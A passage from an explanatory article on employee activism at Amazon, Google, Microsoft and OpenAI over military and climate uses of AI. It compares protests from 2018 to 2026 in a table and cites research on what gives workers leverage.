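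Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to insist on the same two limits. They could sign anonymously. AECJ and other worker groups also pressed the large cloud companies to back Anthropic. This was relevant to Amazon because it was both a major investor in Anthropic and a military supplier.

The immediate results were poor. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it respected the same two limits, which critics disputed. Anthropic sued the government.

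OpenAI's leaders may have emphasised the limits partly to reassure their staff. They also had to answer to customers and the public, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the letter mattered. AECJ lists a Financial Times article about the campaign among its press coverage but reports no concession from Amazon.

The workers asked for less than the Maven protesters had, because they accepted most military use of AI and objected to only two kinds. But their employers could not settle the matter alone. Google could end its part in Maven by letting a contract expire, whereas recent events had shown that a company refusing the Pentagon's terms in 2026 risked government action against it.

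### What gives employees leverage

Researchers have suggested why some of these protests succeeded, but they cannot measure the effects precisely. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers. He attributed their successes to a shared culture and to the strong bargaining power that a shortage of AI specialists gave them. He expected future campaigns to depend on both.

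*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, identifies three arguments workers make for having a say: they are subject to a system, they should have some control over what they make, or they know the system closely enough to spot its harms. The signers of the Amazon letter use all three when they base their case on developing, training and using AI. These arguments may persuade the public that employees deserve a hearing, but they don't create consequences for a company that ignores them.

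The cases differ in several ways that could affect that cost:

| Protest | Names | Job market | Demand | Outside allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | Known inside the company | Tight | One contract and a ban on war work | Academics | Contract ended; policy lasted until 2025 |
| Amazon, climate, 2019 | Public | Tight | A climate plan, with several parts | Investors, climate strikers | Climate Pledge; oil and gas demand refused |
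| Amazon, walkout, 2023 | Visible to colleagues | Layoffs | Climate and remote work | Few | No concession |
| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | Visible to colleagues | Layoffs | One contract | Campaign groups | Dismissals; contract continued |
| Microsoft, Israel, 2024–25 | Leaders public | Layoffs | All contracts with one military | Campaign groups, press coverage | Dismissals; some services ended |
| Google and OpenAI, Pentagon, 2026 | Mixed | Strong for AI researchers | Two limits on military use | Anthropic | Unclear |
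| Amazon, AI letter, 2025 | Anonymous | Layoffs | Climate, work and surveillance | Mostly individuals | No demand met by mid-2026 |

These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, and several of the advantages tend to occur together. Even so, the 2025 letter compares poorly in most columns.

When employees sign a letter under their real names, management can see that they care enough to take a risk, and reporters can talk to them. Anonymity protects staff but loses much of this effect. Far fewer employees signed AECJ's anonymous letter than its named letter of 2019, although anonymity should make signing easier.

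The 2025 letter reached the teams that build Amazon's AI, but at most 0.35% of corporate employees signed it. Gizmodo estimated that the first 6,000 signatures in 2019 equalled about a tenth of the corporate workforce, which seems too high because it implies that Amazon had only 60,000 corporate employees. Even if Amazon had 300,000 then, as it did in 2023, the final 2019 total would have been 2.9% of them, about eight times the 2025 share.

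In the job market of 2018 and 2019, a software engineer who resigned in protest could expect to find another good job quickly. AECJ published its AI letter between two large rounds of layoffs. Better coding tools may also make individual engineers easier to replace. AI researchers still have more power than most employees because they are scarce, but Amazon has laid off some AI specialists too.

Google could meet most of the Maven demand with one decision, but satisfying the AI letter would require Amazon's leaders to change how they buy electricity, manage staff and choose customers. A broad letter can bring together people with different concerns, but it also allows a company to answer the easiest part, as Amazon did when it replied mainly about climate. A narrow demand does not guarantee success, however, since the one over Nimbus failed and the broad one at Microsoft partly succeeded.

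Most of the AI letter's outside supporters signed as individuals. In 2019, investors holding $185.5 billion of Amazon's shares voted with Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ), and their votes were much harder for the board to dismiss than individual signatures. AECJ has since found more useful partners in Seattle's unions and city council, which can impose conditions that Amazon's management would not accept voluntarily.

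The 2019 campaign also gave Amazon's leaders dates to prepare for, first a shareholder meeting and then a walkout. The signers of the AI letter set no deadline and did not threaten to stop work, so the leaders could wait for the publicity to fade.
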